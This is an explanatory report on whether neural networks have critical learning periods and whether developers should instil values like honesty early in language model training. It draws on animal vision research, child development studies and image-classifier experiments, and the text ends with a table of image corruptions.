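# Critical learning periods in neural networks and the case for instilling values early in training

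## What the argument claims and what would test it

A critical period is an early window in which some input has an effect that it cannot have later, and after which hardly anything changes the outcome. The idea comes from developmental biology, where the best-known example is that a kitten raised with one eye closed keeps poor sight in that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) found a similar pattern in artificial neural networks. Image classifiers that were trained too long on blurred pictures at the start stayed less accurate, even after many more rounds of training on sharp ones. Some researchers have since applied the idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots. They argue that if early training has effects that later training cannot remove, a developer who wants an honest model should start training it for honesty early.

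Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Neural networks have an early window in training, and what they learn in it is hard to revise afterwards.
2. Large language models have such a window too.
3. The window exists for dispositions (stable tendencies to act in one way rather than another across many situations, such as telling the truth or declining harmful requests) and not only for perceptual features such as edges and textures.
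4. The window closes before post-training, the late stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.
5. So developers should instil values early.

Each step of the argument can fail even if the earlier steps hold. A language model might have a critical period for learning grammar but none for honesty. Or it might have one for honesty that lasts well into post-training, in which case the usual practice of working on values at the end of training would be no worse than starting early.

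The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "early" can mean from the first token of training or merely before post-training begins. Developers would have to train models quite differently depending on which is meant. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) take the stronger reading, saying of values that "the model should be raised with them, from token zero". In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) warn that tendencies from pretraining "may be difficult to overwrite", but they also report that data about well-behaved AI systems works well when added near the end of pretraining.

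### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training begins from random weights. At each step the training program feeds in a batch of text and computes the loss $L$, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that actually followed. It then works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way:

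$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla L(w_t)$$

The factor $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Optimisers used in practice rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate plays the same role in them. The same rule applies to facts and values, so a cake recipe and a story about an honest clerk change the weights by the same arithmetic. Value instillation is any training step by which developers try to give a model particular dispositions.

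Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the whole training recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining stage on web pages, code and academic papers. The smaller model, with 7 billion weights, trains on this data once, in about 1.4 million updates on batches of about 4.2 million tokens each. It then goes through midtraining, on a much smaller dataset richer in mathematics, code, question answering and instructions, followed by a short stage on long documents. The result is the base model, which can continue almost any text but hasn't yet been trained to act reliably as an assistant.

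That is the work of post-training, which has several parts. In supervised fine-tuning the model trains on example conversations and learns to reproduce the answers. In preference training it gets pairs of answers, one marked as better, and updates raise the probability of the better one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and a score for each determines how the weights move. The Olmo developers later published their post-training learning rates for a related model in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) has a tally of the tokens in each stage. Put together, the stages look like this:

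| Stage | Tokens (Olmo 3, 7B) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | climbs to 3×10⁻⁴, then falls to 3×10⁻⁵ |
| Midtraining | 100 billion | restarts at about 2.1×10⁻⁴, falls to 0 |
| Long documents | 50 billion | climbs to about 2.1×10⁻⁴, falls to 0 |
| Post-training | about 45 billion | 2.5×10⁻⁵ (fine-tuning) and 10⁻⁶ (preference training), both from Olmo Hybrid |

Post-training thus accounts for less than one per cent of the tokens, at learning rates far below the pretraining peak, which is the intuitive reason to think it comes too late to change much. But the learning rate rises again at the start of midtraining, to about 70 per cent of the peak and seven times the rate at which pretraining ended, so a model may be easier to change then than it was a hundred billion tokens earlier. Batch sizes also differ between stages, so these comparisons of learning rates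 are rough.

The border between the stages is also partly a matter of convention. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note that midtraining "lacks a standard definition" and use the term for any intermediate phase that mixes pretraining data with more specialised data. For SmolLM3, another open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* counts 3.2 trillion tokens as midtraining and 8 trillion as pretraining. "Only in midtraining" can therefore mean the last few per cent of a run or more than a quarter of it.

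Developers instill values mostly in post-training. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, write that most production systems still rely on alignment methods that start after pretraining. Post-training uses little data compared with the earlier stages. Tice and colleagues, who took their post-training recipe largely from Olmo 3, fine-tuned on 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, and then on 270,000 preference pairs, 26,000 of them about safety. This fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for pretraining and midtraining.

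The earlier values are instilled, the longer it takes to correct a mistake in them. For the larger Olmo 3 model, everything up to the base model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, while midtraining alone took about a day and a half. A developer who finds a mistake in the values needs a new run of about seven weeks if they have to be instilled from the first token, but only days if midtraining is early enough.

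### Critical and sensitive periods

Biologists also have a weaker notion than the critical period, called the sensitive period. Dehorter and Del Pino (2020), in *Shifting Developmental Trajectories During Critical Periods of Brain Formation*, say there is still no scientific consensus on the distinction and propose basing it on the final result. In a critical period, experience fixes a neural circuit in a configuration that no alternative wiring can replace. In a sensitive period, several configurations are possible and can compensate for one another, and the brain keeps remodelling them into adulthood.

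*How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* gives two examples. Filial imprinting, by which some young animals fix on a parent, probably has a critical period. A human infant's attachment to a caregiver seems to have a sensitive period. A child who misses the experience can still move back towards the typical path, but only with great effort and perhaps not completely.

Researchers who study disease over the life course define the same two terms by risk. *A life course approach to reproductive health* defines a critical period as one in which an exposure affects later health, while the same exposure at other times adds no risk. It defines a sensitive period as one in which an exposure has a stronger effect than at other times. It also suggests that critical periods are more evident in biological subsystems and sensitive periods more likely in behavioural development. If any of this carried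 over to neural networks, dispositions would be a less promising place to look for a critical period.

"Irreversible" also needs qualifying. *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* notes that experimenters have sometimes reopened a closed sensitive period by physiological intervention. Calling an outcome irreversible therefore means only that no method tried so far has reversed it.

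For language models, how much of the five-step argument holds depends on whether a value such as honesty has a critical period or a sensitive period. If the period is critical, post-training cannot produce what early training would have produced. If it is sensitive, post-training can do so with more data or computing time, and the developer has to compare that with what starting over would require.

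### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of early training tend to slide between three claims.

Persistence is the claim that early data has a lasting effect. Much of what a model learns in pretraining persists. For example, a model that learned French in its first weeks of training can usually still produce French at the end. Persistence is desirable in a value, but it is not evidence of a critical period, because the same data might have had an equally lasting effect if the model had seen it later.

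Early advantage is the claim that the same data has a larger effect early than late. A sensitive period requires at least this.

Irreversibility is the claim that later training cannot undo the effects of early training. A model that received certain values early may be unable to lose them, or a model that missed them may be unable to acquire them later. The first can be true without the second, since a value might be very hard to remove and still quite easy to install at the end of training. The case for starting early rests mainly on the inability to acquire values late, because that is what would make post-training too late. Evidence that a value resists removal is good news for safety, but it doesn't show that the value has to be instilled early.

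Only early advantage and irreversibility bear on whether a critical period exists.

### Three tests

To test whether data has more effect early in training, an experimenter gives every model the same amount of it and varies only when it arrives. Few experiments do this. Sam and colleagues introduced safety data at the start of a 600-billion-token training run, or after 20 or 60 per cent of it, so models that started earlier also received more safety data. In the comparison by Tice and colleagues, models that received the data being tested throughout pretraining got roughly ten times as much of it as models that received it only near the end.

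Minder and colleagues compared models given the same amount of training on values. They had a language model write short first-person comments on pretraining documents from the standpoint of an assistant with the desired values, then trained one model on these comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only in midtraining. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early training, because the first model was still being trained on comments long after any early window would have closed. A stricter test would stop the comments after, say, the first tenth of pretraining.

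The learning rate is another complication because it changes over the course of training. If it has fallen by the time the late data arrives, each late example moves the weights less. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that the pretraining schedule affects how well later fine-tuning works. An apparent window may therefore come from a setting that developers choose and can change, rather than from a loss of plasticity in the network.

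To test whether a disposition persists under later training, the experimenter trains every model further on something else and then measures the disposition again. Sam and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety, because earlier work had shown that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

Testing the argument requires measuring models after further training, because a measurement taken straight after post-training can miss the effect of early exposure. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), the experimenters trained models on web text, then on a music dataset, then on a collection of instructions. For some models, the web stage included a little of the music data. After the music stage, models with and without this early exposure performed about equally well on music. After the instruction stage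 they differed substantially, and the models with early exposure had often kept more of their music performance.

To test whether the effect of missing data early is irreversible, the experimenter takes a model that missed it and strengthens the later training with more tokens, a higher learning rate or a longer run. Achille and colleagues gave their networks 160 more passes through the sharp images after the blur ended, as many as they gave the network trained only on sharp images.

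A recovery test can rule out a critical period more easily than it can confirm one. If the model catches up even once, it has no critical period for that disposition, and the amount of extra data it needed is a measure of how sensitive the early window was. If it fails to catch up, the window may be critical, or the experimenter may have stopped too soon. Failure is therefore more convincing evidence of a critical period when the experimenter tries several strengths of later training and the gap stops shrinking as the strength increases.

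### An effect that lasts without a critical period

Suppose a developer trains three copies of a model on a trillion tokens each (every number in this example is invented). The value data is a billion tokens of stories in which an AI system admits its mistakes. One copy gets the stories in the first tenth of pretraining, another gets them in the last tenth, and the third, plain copy gets ordinary web text instead. All three then go through identical post-training and further fine-tuning on mathematics. The developer puts each copy in 1,000 situations where hiding an error would be easy and counts how often it admits the error. Finally, the developer trains the plain copy on the same billion tokens of stories.

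| Copy | After post-training | After mathematics | After late stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories early | 80% | 74% | |
| Stories late | 80% | 74% | |
| Plain | 55% | 50% | 74% |

After the mathematics training, the copy that had the early stories still admits its errors 24 percentage points more often than the plain copy. But the timing of the stories made no difference. The copy with late stories does exactly as well, and the plain copy catches up when given the same dose after all other training. A developer who trained only the early-story and plain copies might well conclude, wrongly, that honesty has to be instilled early. The early effect lasted because nothing in the web text or the mathematics strongly counteracted it.

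If the late copy had reached only 64 per cent after the mathematics, and the plain copy had needed four billion tokens of stories to reach 74 per cent, the model would have had a sensitive period for honesty. With a critical period, the plain copy would have stalled at about 62 per cent whether it received one billion, four billion or sixteen billion tokens of stories.

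## Critical periods in animals and children

### Closing one eye

In the early 1960s, the Harvard physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel set out to learn how cells in the visual cortex, where signals from the two eyes first come together, acquire their responses. Doctors already knew that children born with a cataract, a clouded lens, often see badly for life even after a surgeon has removed it. In *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, Wiesel (1981) recalls that rearing kittens in total darkness proved difficult, so he and Hubel instead stitched one eye of each kitten shut and kept the other as a control. A closed lid lets in some light but no shapes.

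Weeks or months after closing one of a kitten's eyes, Hubel and Wiesel used an electrode to record from cells in its cortex. They showed patterns to each eye in turn and noted which eye could make each cell fire. In a normal kitten, each eye influences about 85 per cent of the cells. *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1970) reported that after three months of closure from birth, the closed eye influenced about 7 per cent. The kittens were blind in that eye, although it looked healthy. Cells in the relay station between eye and cortex had shrunk but still responded briskly to light, so the fault had to lie where their fibres reached the cortex. Three months of closure in an adult cat had no such effect.

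Near the start of the fourth week of life, kittens quite suddenly became vulnerable to damage from having one eye closed. They stayed highly vulnerable until some time between the sixth and eighth weeks, and by Hubel and Wiesel's first estimate the vulnerability was gone by the end of the third month. At its height, closing the eye for six days did roughly as much damage as closing it for the first three months of life.

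Wiesel and Hubel also tried to undo the damage by reopening the eye. After up to five years, the cortex had recovered very little, though the cats regained some sight. In 1965 they had already described this behavioural recovery as "slow and inadequate", even in animals that had to rely on the deprived eye because the other was now shut.

Tests of sight and tests of neurons can give different answers about whether an animal has recovered from early visual deprivation. Wiesel describes a monkey that had one eye closed from day 21 to day 30 and then lived for four years with both eyes open. At first it seemed blind in the deprived eye. Acuity in that eye eventually reached about 20/80 to 20/100, compared with 20/40 in the other, but most cells in its visual cortex still did not respond to the deprived eye. The monkey also developed a squint, which may have limited the cortex's recovery.

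### How firm the edges of the window are

The first estimate of when the critical period ends was based on a single cat. In *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited*, Mitchell and Maurer (2022) point out that Hubel and Wiesel closed one of the cat's eyes at four months but did not record from its cortex until 16 months later, after it had spent a long time with both eyes open and could have recovered.

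Later researchers kept the length of the closure fixed and varied the age at which it began. Olson and Freeman (1980) closed one eye for 10 to 12 days in 14 kittens of different ages. Jones and colleagues used four-week closures in 16 kittens at five ages. To put both on one scale, Mitchell and Maurer compute an index from the percentage $p$ of cells that the open eye dominates and the percentage $N$ that the same eye dominates in normal cats:

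$$d = \frac{p - N}{100 - N}$$

The index $d$ is 0 when closure has no effect and 1 when the open eye dominates every cell. To use invented figures, if that eye normally dominated 45 per cent of cells and dominated 89 per cent after the closure, $d$ would be 44/55, or 0.8.

The cat studies suggest that vulnerability begins in the second week, peaks between the fourth and fifth, and then declines slowly. When one eye was closed for three months, the open eye still dominated 56 per cent of cells if closure began at four months and 42 per cent if it began at ten. Daw and colleagues found a shift in dominance in cats whose closure began at eight or nine months and no significant effect at twelve. The estimated end of the window has therefore moved from three months to about a year, but the new estimate is based on only six cats at eight or nine months and four at twelve. Uncertainty in the kitten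 curve also affects the comparison with neural networks, because Achille and colleagues modelled one of their network experiments on Olson and Freeman's design.

Giffin and Mitchell (1978) closed and later reopened one eye in kittens, then measured what the kittens could see rather than what their cells responded to. Just after the eye reopened, the kittens appeared to have no form vision in it, but its acuity improved over weeks. Longer closures made the improvement slower and the final acuity lower. Kittens with an eye closed from near birth to four months still regained a good deal of acuity. Only much longer closures, lasting until the cats were between 8 and 45 months old, left any animals without form vision in that eye. This happened to five of the eight cats in this group, and the other three ended with acuity between a ninth and a forty-fifth of normal.

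Different parts of vision also have different critical periods. Daw and colleagues (1978) closed one eye in each kitten and showed the kittens contours moving in only one direction, then switched the open eye and the direction at the same time. Most cells ended up preferring the eye that was open last and the direction seen first, so at that age the cortex could still change its preferred eye but not its preferred direction. *Multiple sensitive periods in the development of the primate visual system* (1986) also reports windows of different lengths in monkeys. The window for the basic sensitivity of the light receptors lasted three to six months, and the one for fine spatial vision lasted about 25 months.

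### Why one closed eye is worse than two

Disuse doesn't explain the damage from closing one eye, because closing both harms each eye less. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* recounts that when Wiesel and Hubel deprived kittens of vision in both eyes from birth, more than half of the cells went on responding to both. When they covered the two eyes on alternate days, so that both got plenty of use but never together, nearly every cell came to respond to only one eye.

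Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the fibres from the two eyes compete for space on the same cells. In the layer of a monkey's cortex where the fibres arrive, the two eyes normally supply alternating bands about half a millimetre wide. If one eye is kept shut for long enough, the open eye's bands widen and the closed eye's bands shrink to slivers.

Guillery (1972) tested directly whether the two eyes compete. He closed one eye of a kitten and destroyed a small patch of retina in the other, so that in one part of the visual field the closed eye faced no competition. Relay cells serving the closed eye grew to normal size in that part and stayed small elsewhere. Disuse does not easily explain this difference, because all of the cells had been equally deprived of patterned light. A later mathematical model of learning in two pathways is intended to capture the same kind of competition.

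The same mechanism can also reverse the damage early on, if the deprived eye is opened and the good one closed. When Blakemore and Van Sluyters (1974) did this for nine weeks, kittens that started at five weeks of age switched completely to the eye that had been shut, and kittens that started at fourteen weeks didn't switch at all. Movshon (1976), in *Reversal of the Physiological Effects of Monocular Deprivation*, measured the decline at closer intervals in 23 kittens, swapping which eye was closed at four, five, six or seven weeks and recording between 3 and 63 days later. The switch was fastest at four weeks. Waiting longer first slowed it and then limited how far it went.

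Movshon proposes that the window has two phases. At first every cell can change, but more slowly with age. Later, more and more cells become fixed, while the rest change as readily as before. In the terms used earlier, the first phase looks like a sensitive period and the second like a critical one. An experimenter who studied only kittens in the first phase would see slow learning and could make up for it with more time.

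After reversal, the eye that had been good loses cells in turn, and the gains in acuity often fade. The best results came from covering the good eye for 50 to 70 per cent of each day and leaving both eyes open for the rest, which could give both stable, normal acuity. Doctors who patch a child's stronger eye follow much the same routine.

Mitchell and Maurer point out that closing an eye can still cause damage after the age at which that damage can be repaired. In monkeys, switching which eye was closed reversed the shift fully at five and a half weeks, by half at eight weeks and not at all after nine and a half months. Yet a monkey whose eye was first closed at twelve months still showed a clear effect. The cortex could therefore still change at an age when this remedy had stopped working.

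In *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025) argue that competition between the eyes affects only one of the cortex's two inputs. Each half of the cortex receives signals from the eye on the opposite side of the head and from the eye on its own side. In mice, the response to the opposite eye falls by the same amount whether an experimenter closes that eye alone or both eyes. The response to the same-side eye arrives later, needs good vision to develop, and depends on the other eye's activity.

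They say this also explains why vision seems not to matter in the first week after a kitten or mouse opens its eyes. Closing the opposite eye in that week also stunts the other eye's connections, so the balance between the two doesn't shift and the standard measure shows no effect. On their account, the critical period has no real opening, because the cortex has been learning all along, but it does close. Their argument doesn't challenge the evidence that closure makes early damage last.

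### What closes the window, and what reopens it

The critical period for vision ends at least partly because of the animal's visual experience, not because of age alone. Cynader and Mitchell (1980), in *Prolonged sensitivity to monocular deprivation in dark-reared cats*, found that cats kept in the dark before one eye was closed remained vulnerable to the closure whatever their age. Mower (1991) showed that rearing in darkness slows both the rise and the decline of this sensitivity, and that darkness after six to eight weeks of normal vision also delays the decline. Stitching both eyelids shut does not have this effect, presumably because dim light still gets through and makes the visual cells fire.

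Much of the research on how critical periods work uses mice. Takao Hensch and colleagues (1998) studied mice that release too little GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. In these mice, closing one eye did not shift the cortex's responses towards the open eye. Giving them diazepam, which strengthens the effect of GABA, restored the shift. This and related results led to the standard account, in which the critical period opens when inhibitory cells mature and closes as the balance between excitation and inhibition changes and structural "brakes" build up. Mitchell and Maurer list several of these brakes: proteins in the insulating sheath of nerve fibres; Lynx1, a protein that damps one of the brain's signalling systems; and the perineuronal net, a mesh of molecules that forms around inhibitory cells.

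Gorzek and Trachtenberg give inhibition nearly the opposite role. They cite recordings in which excitation and inhibition were already balanced when the eyes opened. They also note that when a young animal loses vision in one eye, inhibition first drops briefly, which they think allows the cortex to change. In their view, mature inhibition fixes that change in place. Both sides agree that something in the tissue actively keeps the adult cortex from changing. If so, removing it should make the cortex plastic again.

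Several experiments have given adult animals the plasticity of a critical period. Pizzorusso and colleagues (2002) dissolved the perineuronal nets of adult rats with an enzyme, and closing one eye then shifted their cortex as it would in a young animal. Other groups transplanted immature inhibitory cells into the cortex of adult mice. A second critical period opened about 34 days later, when the transplanted cells had reached the age at which a mouse's own cells are thought to open the first. Deleting the receptor NgR1 from cells in one layer of the cortex kept adult mice as plastic as juveniles.

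Darkness was the simplest treatment. After ten days without light, adult rats became vulnerable again to having one eye closed for three days, and rats with one eye shut from infancy to adulthood regained much of the lost vision. Kittens that had lost acuity because one eye was closed for a week at 30 days of age returned to normal about a week after spending ten days in the dark.

The darkness treatment also has an age limit. It worked in kittens at 186 days of age but failed at 191, and it has no effect in adult cats. The molecular findings have not helped people so far. Existing drugs that act on the same molecules did not improve patients' vision.

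These experiments qualify the idea of a critical period in kittens without overturning it. Ordinary experience after the window, even years of it, does not restore what the animal lost, but some unusual interventions do, in some species and up to a certain age.

### Children whose sight came late

A cataract can deprive a baby's eye of normal vision, as Hubel and Wiesel did surgically in animals, and the deprivation lasts until surgeons remove the cataract, which happens at different ages in different children. Babies born with a dense cataract in one eye end up with the best acuity if they are treated before six to eight weeks. Deprivation that starts after birth can still harm acuity at any time in about the first ten years, though it does less harm the later it begins. An adult who develops a cataract usually sees normally after it is removed, even after having it for many years.

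The length of the window again depends on the ability, as these estimates from Mitchell and Maurer's review show:

| Visual ability | Matures by | Deprivation can damage it until |
|---|---|---|
| Acuity | 6 to 7 years | about 10 years |
| Tracking moving patterns equally well in both directions | about 2 years | 18 months |
| Seeing the overall direction of many moving dots | about 12 years | about 1 year |

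When an ability develops does not predict when it is vulnerable to damage. The ability that takes longest to mature is vulnerable for the shortest time, while visual acuity remains vulnerable for years after it reaches adult level.

Some of the harm from early visual deprivation cannot be detected at first. Babies who are treated early for a cataract in one eye, and whose other eye is patched for long enough, reach normal acuity by their first birthday. From about the age of two, their acuity falls behind that of other children. Maurer and her colleagues call this a sleeper effect.

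For simple abilities such as acuity, children with one bad eye generally do worse than children with two, just as kittens do. For more complex abilities, children with two bad eyes do worse. Children treated for a cataract in one eye need about 1.5 times the normal signal to tell which way a field of dots is moving, while children treated in both eyes need 4.9 times the normal signal. Mitchell and Maurer suggest that when neither eye supplies any pattern, hearing takes over part of the cortex that would have served sight, whereas one good eye is enough to prevent this.

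There is little evidence on how much vision children can gain if they first see late. A Tibetan girl who had probably been blind from birth had surgery at 44 months. She looked at objects within minutes of the bandages coming off, reached for them within a quarter of an hour, and walked around obstacles by the end of the first day. Larger groups of children in India and Africa also improve after late surgery, but many of them had some sight earlier in life. In one Indian group of 246, doctors could not establish whether 116 of the children had had cataracts since birth. These groups therefore show how sight recovers after a childhood of poor vision, but not how much children can gain after total deprivation from birth.

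The limits on recovery seem to be separate from those on damage. Maurer and colleagues (2006) followed children treated in infancy for cataracts in both eyes. Those first measured between ages five and nine improved faster than normal at seeing coarse patterns and closed all or most of the gap with normal vision. They made no such gains with fine patterns, and children first measured at eleven or later did not improve in the next two years. Jeon and colleagues (2012) found that adults can still improve. Seven adults with the same history played a first-person shooter game for 40 hours over four weeks. Most improved in acuity and in seeing contrast and motion, and the gains were still there nine months later, though none of these abilities became normal.

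### Language, and the language an adoptee has lost

Language is the usual example of a human critical period outside the senses. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, gave an online grammar quiz to about 670,000 native speakers and learners of English. They fitted a model that separates the age at which people start learning from their years of practice. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays roughly level until about age 17 and then declines, and that learners who start after the age of 10 to 12 rarely reach native level.

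Van der Slik and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *Critical Period Claim Revisited* and argued that for many later learners a steady decline fits better than a sudden drop, and that the shape of the decline depends on the kind of learner. People who start learning a language at 17 also tend to leave school, take jobs and go on using their first language, and a quiz can't separate the effects of those changes from the effects of a change in the brain. Adults do learn the grammar of new languages, often well, so in this report's terms grammar has a sensitive period. Speech sounds come closer to having a critical period. Gorzek and Trachtenberg treat the loss of certain sound distinctions as permanent in people who never heard them early.

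International adoptees are the opposite case, because they heard a first language early and then lost all contact with it. Pallier and colleagues (2003) scanned eight adults born in Korea whom French families had adopted between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees could not pick out Korean sentences from sentences in other languages they didn't know, and their brains responded no differently to Korean than to those languages. These results suggest that several years of a first language had left no trace.

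Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017) looked for traces of the birth language in another way. They trained 29 Dutch adults, adopted from Korea as small children, to tell apart Korean consonants that Dutch doesn't distinguish, and gave matched Dutch adults the same training. The adoptees learned faster, and their pronunciation improved more. About half of them had left Korea before they were six months old, too young to speak, and they did as well as those who had left at 17 months or later.

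The effect of hearing a language early in life can persist through decades without hearing it, and show only when the person starts to relearn it. But the study does not show that a Dutch adult could never learn the same consonants with enough practice. It also compares people who heard Korean early with people who never heard it, so it does not show whether the same months of Korean at age ten would have worked as well. Researchers have since imitated the adoptees' situation in speech models, where they can control the order and amount of each language.

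### Foster care in Bucharest

In most studies of deprived children, researchers can't tell whether the children who left an institution early were different to begin with. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem in its main comparison by assigning children at random. It enrolled 136 children between about six months and two and a half years old who were living in Romanian institutions, and placed a randomly chosen half with foster families. The other half remained in their existing care. A third group, growing up with their own families, served as a reference.

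In *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson et al., 2007), the foster children averaged 86 at 42 months on a developmental scale on which 100 is typical, compared with 77 for the institutional group and 103 for children in ordinary families. At 54 months, the groups' average IQ scores were 81, 73 and 109, respectively. Foster care closed about a third of the gap between the institutional group and children in ordinary families at the first test and about a fifth at the second.

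The children's attachment to a caregiver recovered further. Smyke and colleagues (2010) classed 49 per cent of the foster children as securely attached at 42 months, compared with 18 per cent of the institutional group and 65 per cent of children in ordinary families. The foster children had made up about two thirds of the gap between the other two groups.

Children who moved to a family before 18 months averaged 94 at the 42-month test, those who moved between 18 and 24 months averaged 89, and those who moved later averaged about 80. Secure attachment was also more common among children placed before the age of two. The trial randomised foster care but not the age of placement, so these results do not prove that a critical period ends at about two, though they are often taken as proof. A child who moved at 30 months had spent longer in the institution and had less time with the new family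 before the test, so longer deprivation could produce the same decline in scores as a critical period. Even the children who moved late gained something. The trial is fairly good evidence of a sensitive period for social bonds and weaker evidence of a critical one.

### When attitudes settle

None of these cases concerns values. The closest human evidence comes from repeated surveys of the same people's political and social attitudes over several years.

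In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin (1989) compared two hypotheses. According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, people are easily swayed in late adolescence and early adulthood, after which their openness drops sharply and stays low. The alternative holds that people grow steadily more resistant throughout life. The study used American election surveys from 1956 to 1980 that had interviewed the same voters more than once, and a statistical model that separates real change from careless or inconsistent answers. Adults aged 18 to 25 had the least stable attitudes. Above that age, stability was high and did not keep rising. The oldest voters gave less consistent answers, but according to the model this was due to noisier answering rather than real change.

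Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, asked how much of the change in adults' survey answers lasts. They used 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed its American respondents three times, two years apart. When someone's answer changes between the first and second interviews, the third answer should be closer to the second if the person has updated their view. If the person has a settled disposition and the change was temporary, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. For most questions, the data fit settled dispositions better, and most changes faded by the next interview. Lasting change was somewhat more common among the young, and more common for public behaviour and beliefs about prominent issues than for private attitudes.

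So adult attitudes are quite stable, and many of the changes that a survey picks up are temporary. But they aren't frozen.

Neither study shows a critical period like the kitten's, because neither controlled what people experienced. Hubel and Wiesel chose the age at which each eye closed, and they and their successors then spent years trying to reverse the result by several methods. Most people in the surveys kept the same friends, churches, newspapers and neighbours, so their attitudes may have stayed stable because they met little pressure to change. Young adults leave home, study, take first jobs and meet new people, so a burst of change between 18 and 25 could come from new experiences as easily as from a more pliable mind. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to give a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old the same strong and lasting change of surroundings, see whether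 the older one changed less, and then test whether longer exposure made up the difference.

The ages also fit poorly with the case for starting early. The attitudes in these surveys are most open to change at around 20, a decade or more after people learn to see and speak.

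## Deprivation experiments on image-recognition networks

An experimenter can control every picture used to train a neural network. The networks in these experiments are mostly image classifiers, which take in a picture's colour values and return a probability for each label on a fixed list. Most of them were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. One pass through all the training pictures is called an epoch, and a run often lasts 160 epochs or more. The experimenter then measures the network's accuracy on test pictures that were not used in training.

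All but two of the papers appeared between 2017 and 2024 and are now dated. Their networks have hundreds of times fewer weights than even a small language model such as the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. The papers still matter because they introduced the idea of a critical period in artificial networks.

### Blurred pictures

Achille and colleagues imitated a cataract by shrinking each training picture to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it back to 32 by 32, which keeps broad shapes and colours but destroys fine detail. They trained convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the picture, on these blurred pictures for the first $t_0$ epochs. Every network then trained on sharp pictures for 160 epochs.

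Networks that saw blurred images for longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs finished clearly worse than a network that saw only sharp images, with up to three times the error rate. The damage grew smoothly the longer the blurring lasted, much as a kitten's final acuity falls with the time its eye is kept closed.

A second experiment limited the blur to 40 epochs and varied when it began, as Olson and Freeman had varied the age at which they closed a kitten's eye. Final accuracy fell most when the blur began around epoch 30, midway through the phase when a normal network improves fastest. Blur that began after accuracy would normally have levelled off did little or no harm. Evidently, a network that has learned to use fine detail doesn't permanently lose that ability when the detail is temporarily removed.

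The damage is partly visible in the filters of the network's first layer. Many of them respond to fine detail after normal training, but after training on blurred pictures they respond only to gradual changes in brightness and colour. When the sharp pictures came too late, the filters stayed this way, even though every picture now contained fine detail that would have helped.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections between its layers. The accuracies were about one percentage point below the originals but fell in the same way as the blur period got longer, which supports the basic finding. The paper is a short preprint by a single author, covering one kind of network and one set of pictures, so it is weak evidence on its own.

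### Upside-down pictures, swapped labels and noise

Other early deficits did no lasting harm. In one experiment, Achille and colleagues turned every picture upside down for the first part of training. In another, they permuted the labels, so that the network might have to answer "ship" for every cat. Once they corrected the pictures or labels, the network quickly reached normal accuracy, even after a long deficit. They compare this with human adults, who can adapt to seeing the world upside down.

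The label experiment is probably the most relevant one in the paper for instilling values. The network had to learn what a cat looks like in order to call it a ship, so correcting it meant changing only which label went with which picture. A base model may be similar. If it already represents the difference between honest and dishonest answers, post-training only has to change which one it gives, and honesty should have no critical period, as in the label experiment. But honesty may instead depend on internal features that form only when the early training data requires them. In that case the blur experiment is the better comparison, and we should expect a critical period. Experiments on image classifiers can't show which of these is true of a language model.

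Pure noise did less damage than blur. Each picture was a fixed pattern of random pixels with a label attached, so the network could only memorise which pattern went with which label. Blank pictures would not have worked, because the network would have learned a trivial answer and then been unable to train on anything else. Blurred pictures convey some information about real objects, but they also lead the network to learn that pictures have no fine structure. Noise teaches it nothing about pictures, true or false. Achille and colleagues compare this to the cats that stayed vulnerable to eye closure after growing up in the dark.

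Pawlak tried a longer list of deficits, all at the same moderate severity, with the usual falling learning rate:

| Loss of final accuracy | Type of corruption |
|---|---|
| None measurable | Changed brightness, changed colour saturation, spatter |
| Under 2 percentage points | Fog, frost, snow, impulse noise, and Gaussian, defocus, motion and zoom blur |
| Over 2 percentage points | Pixelation, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, glass blur, Gaussian noise, speckle noise |

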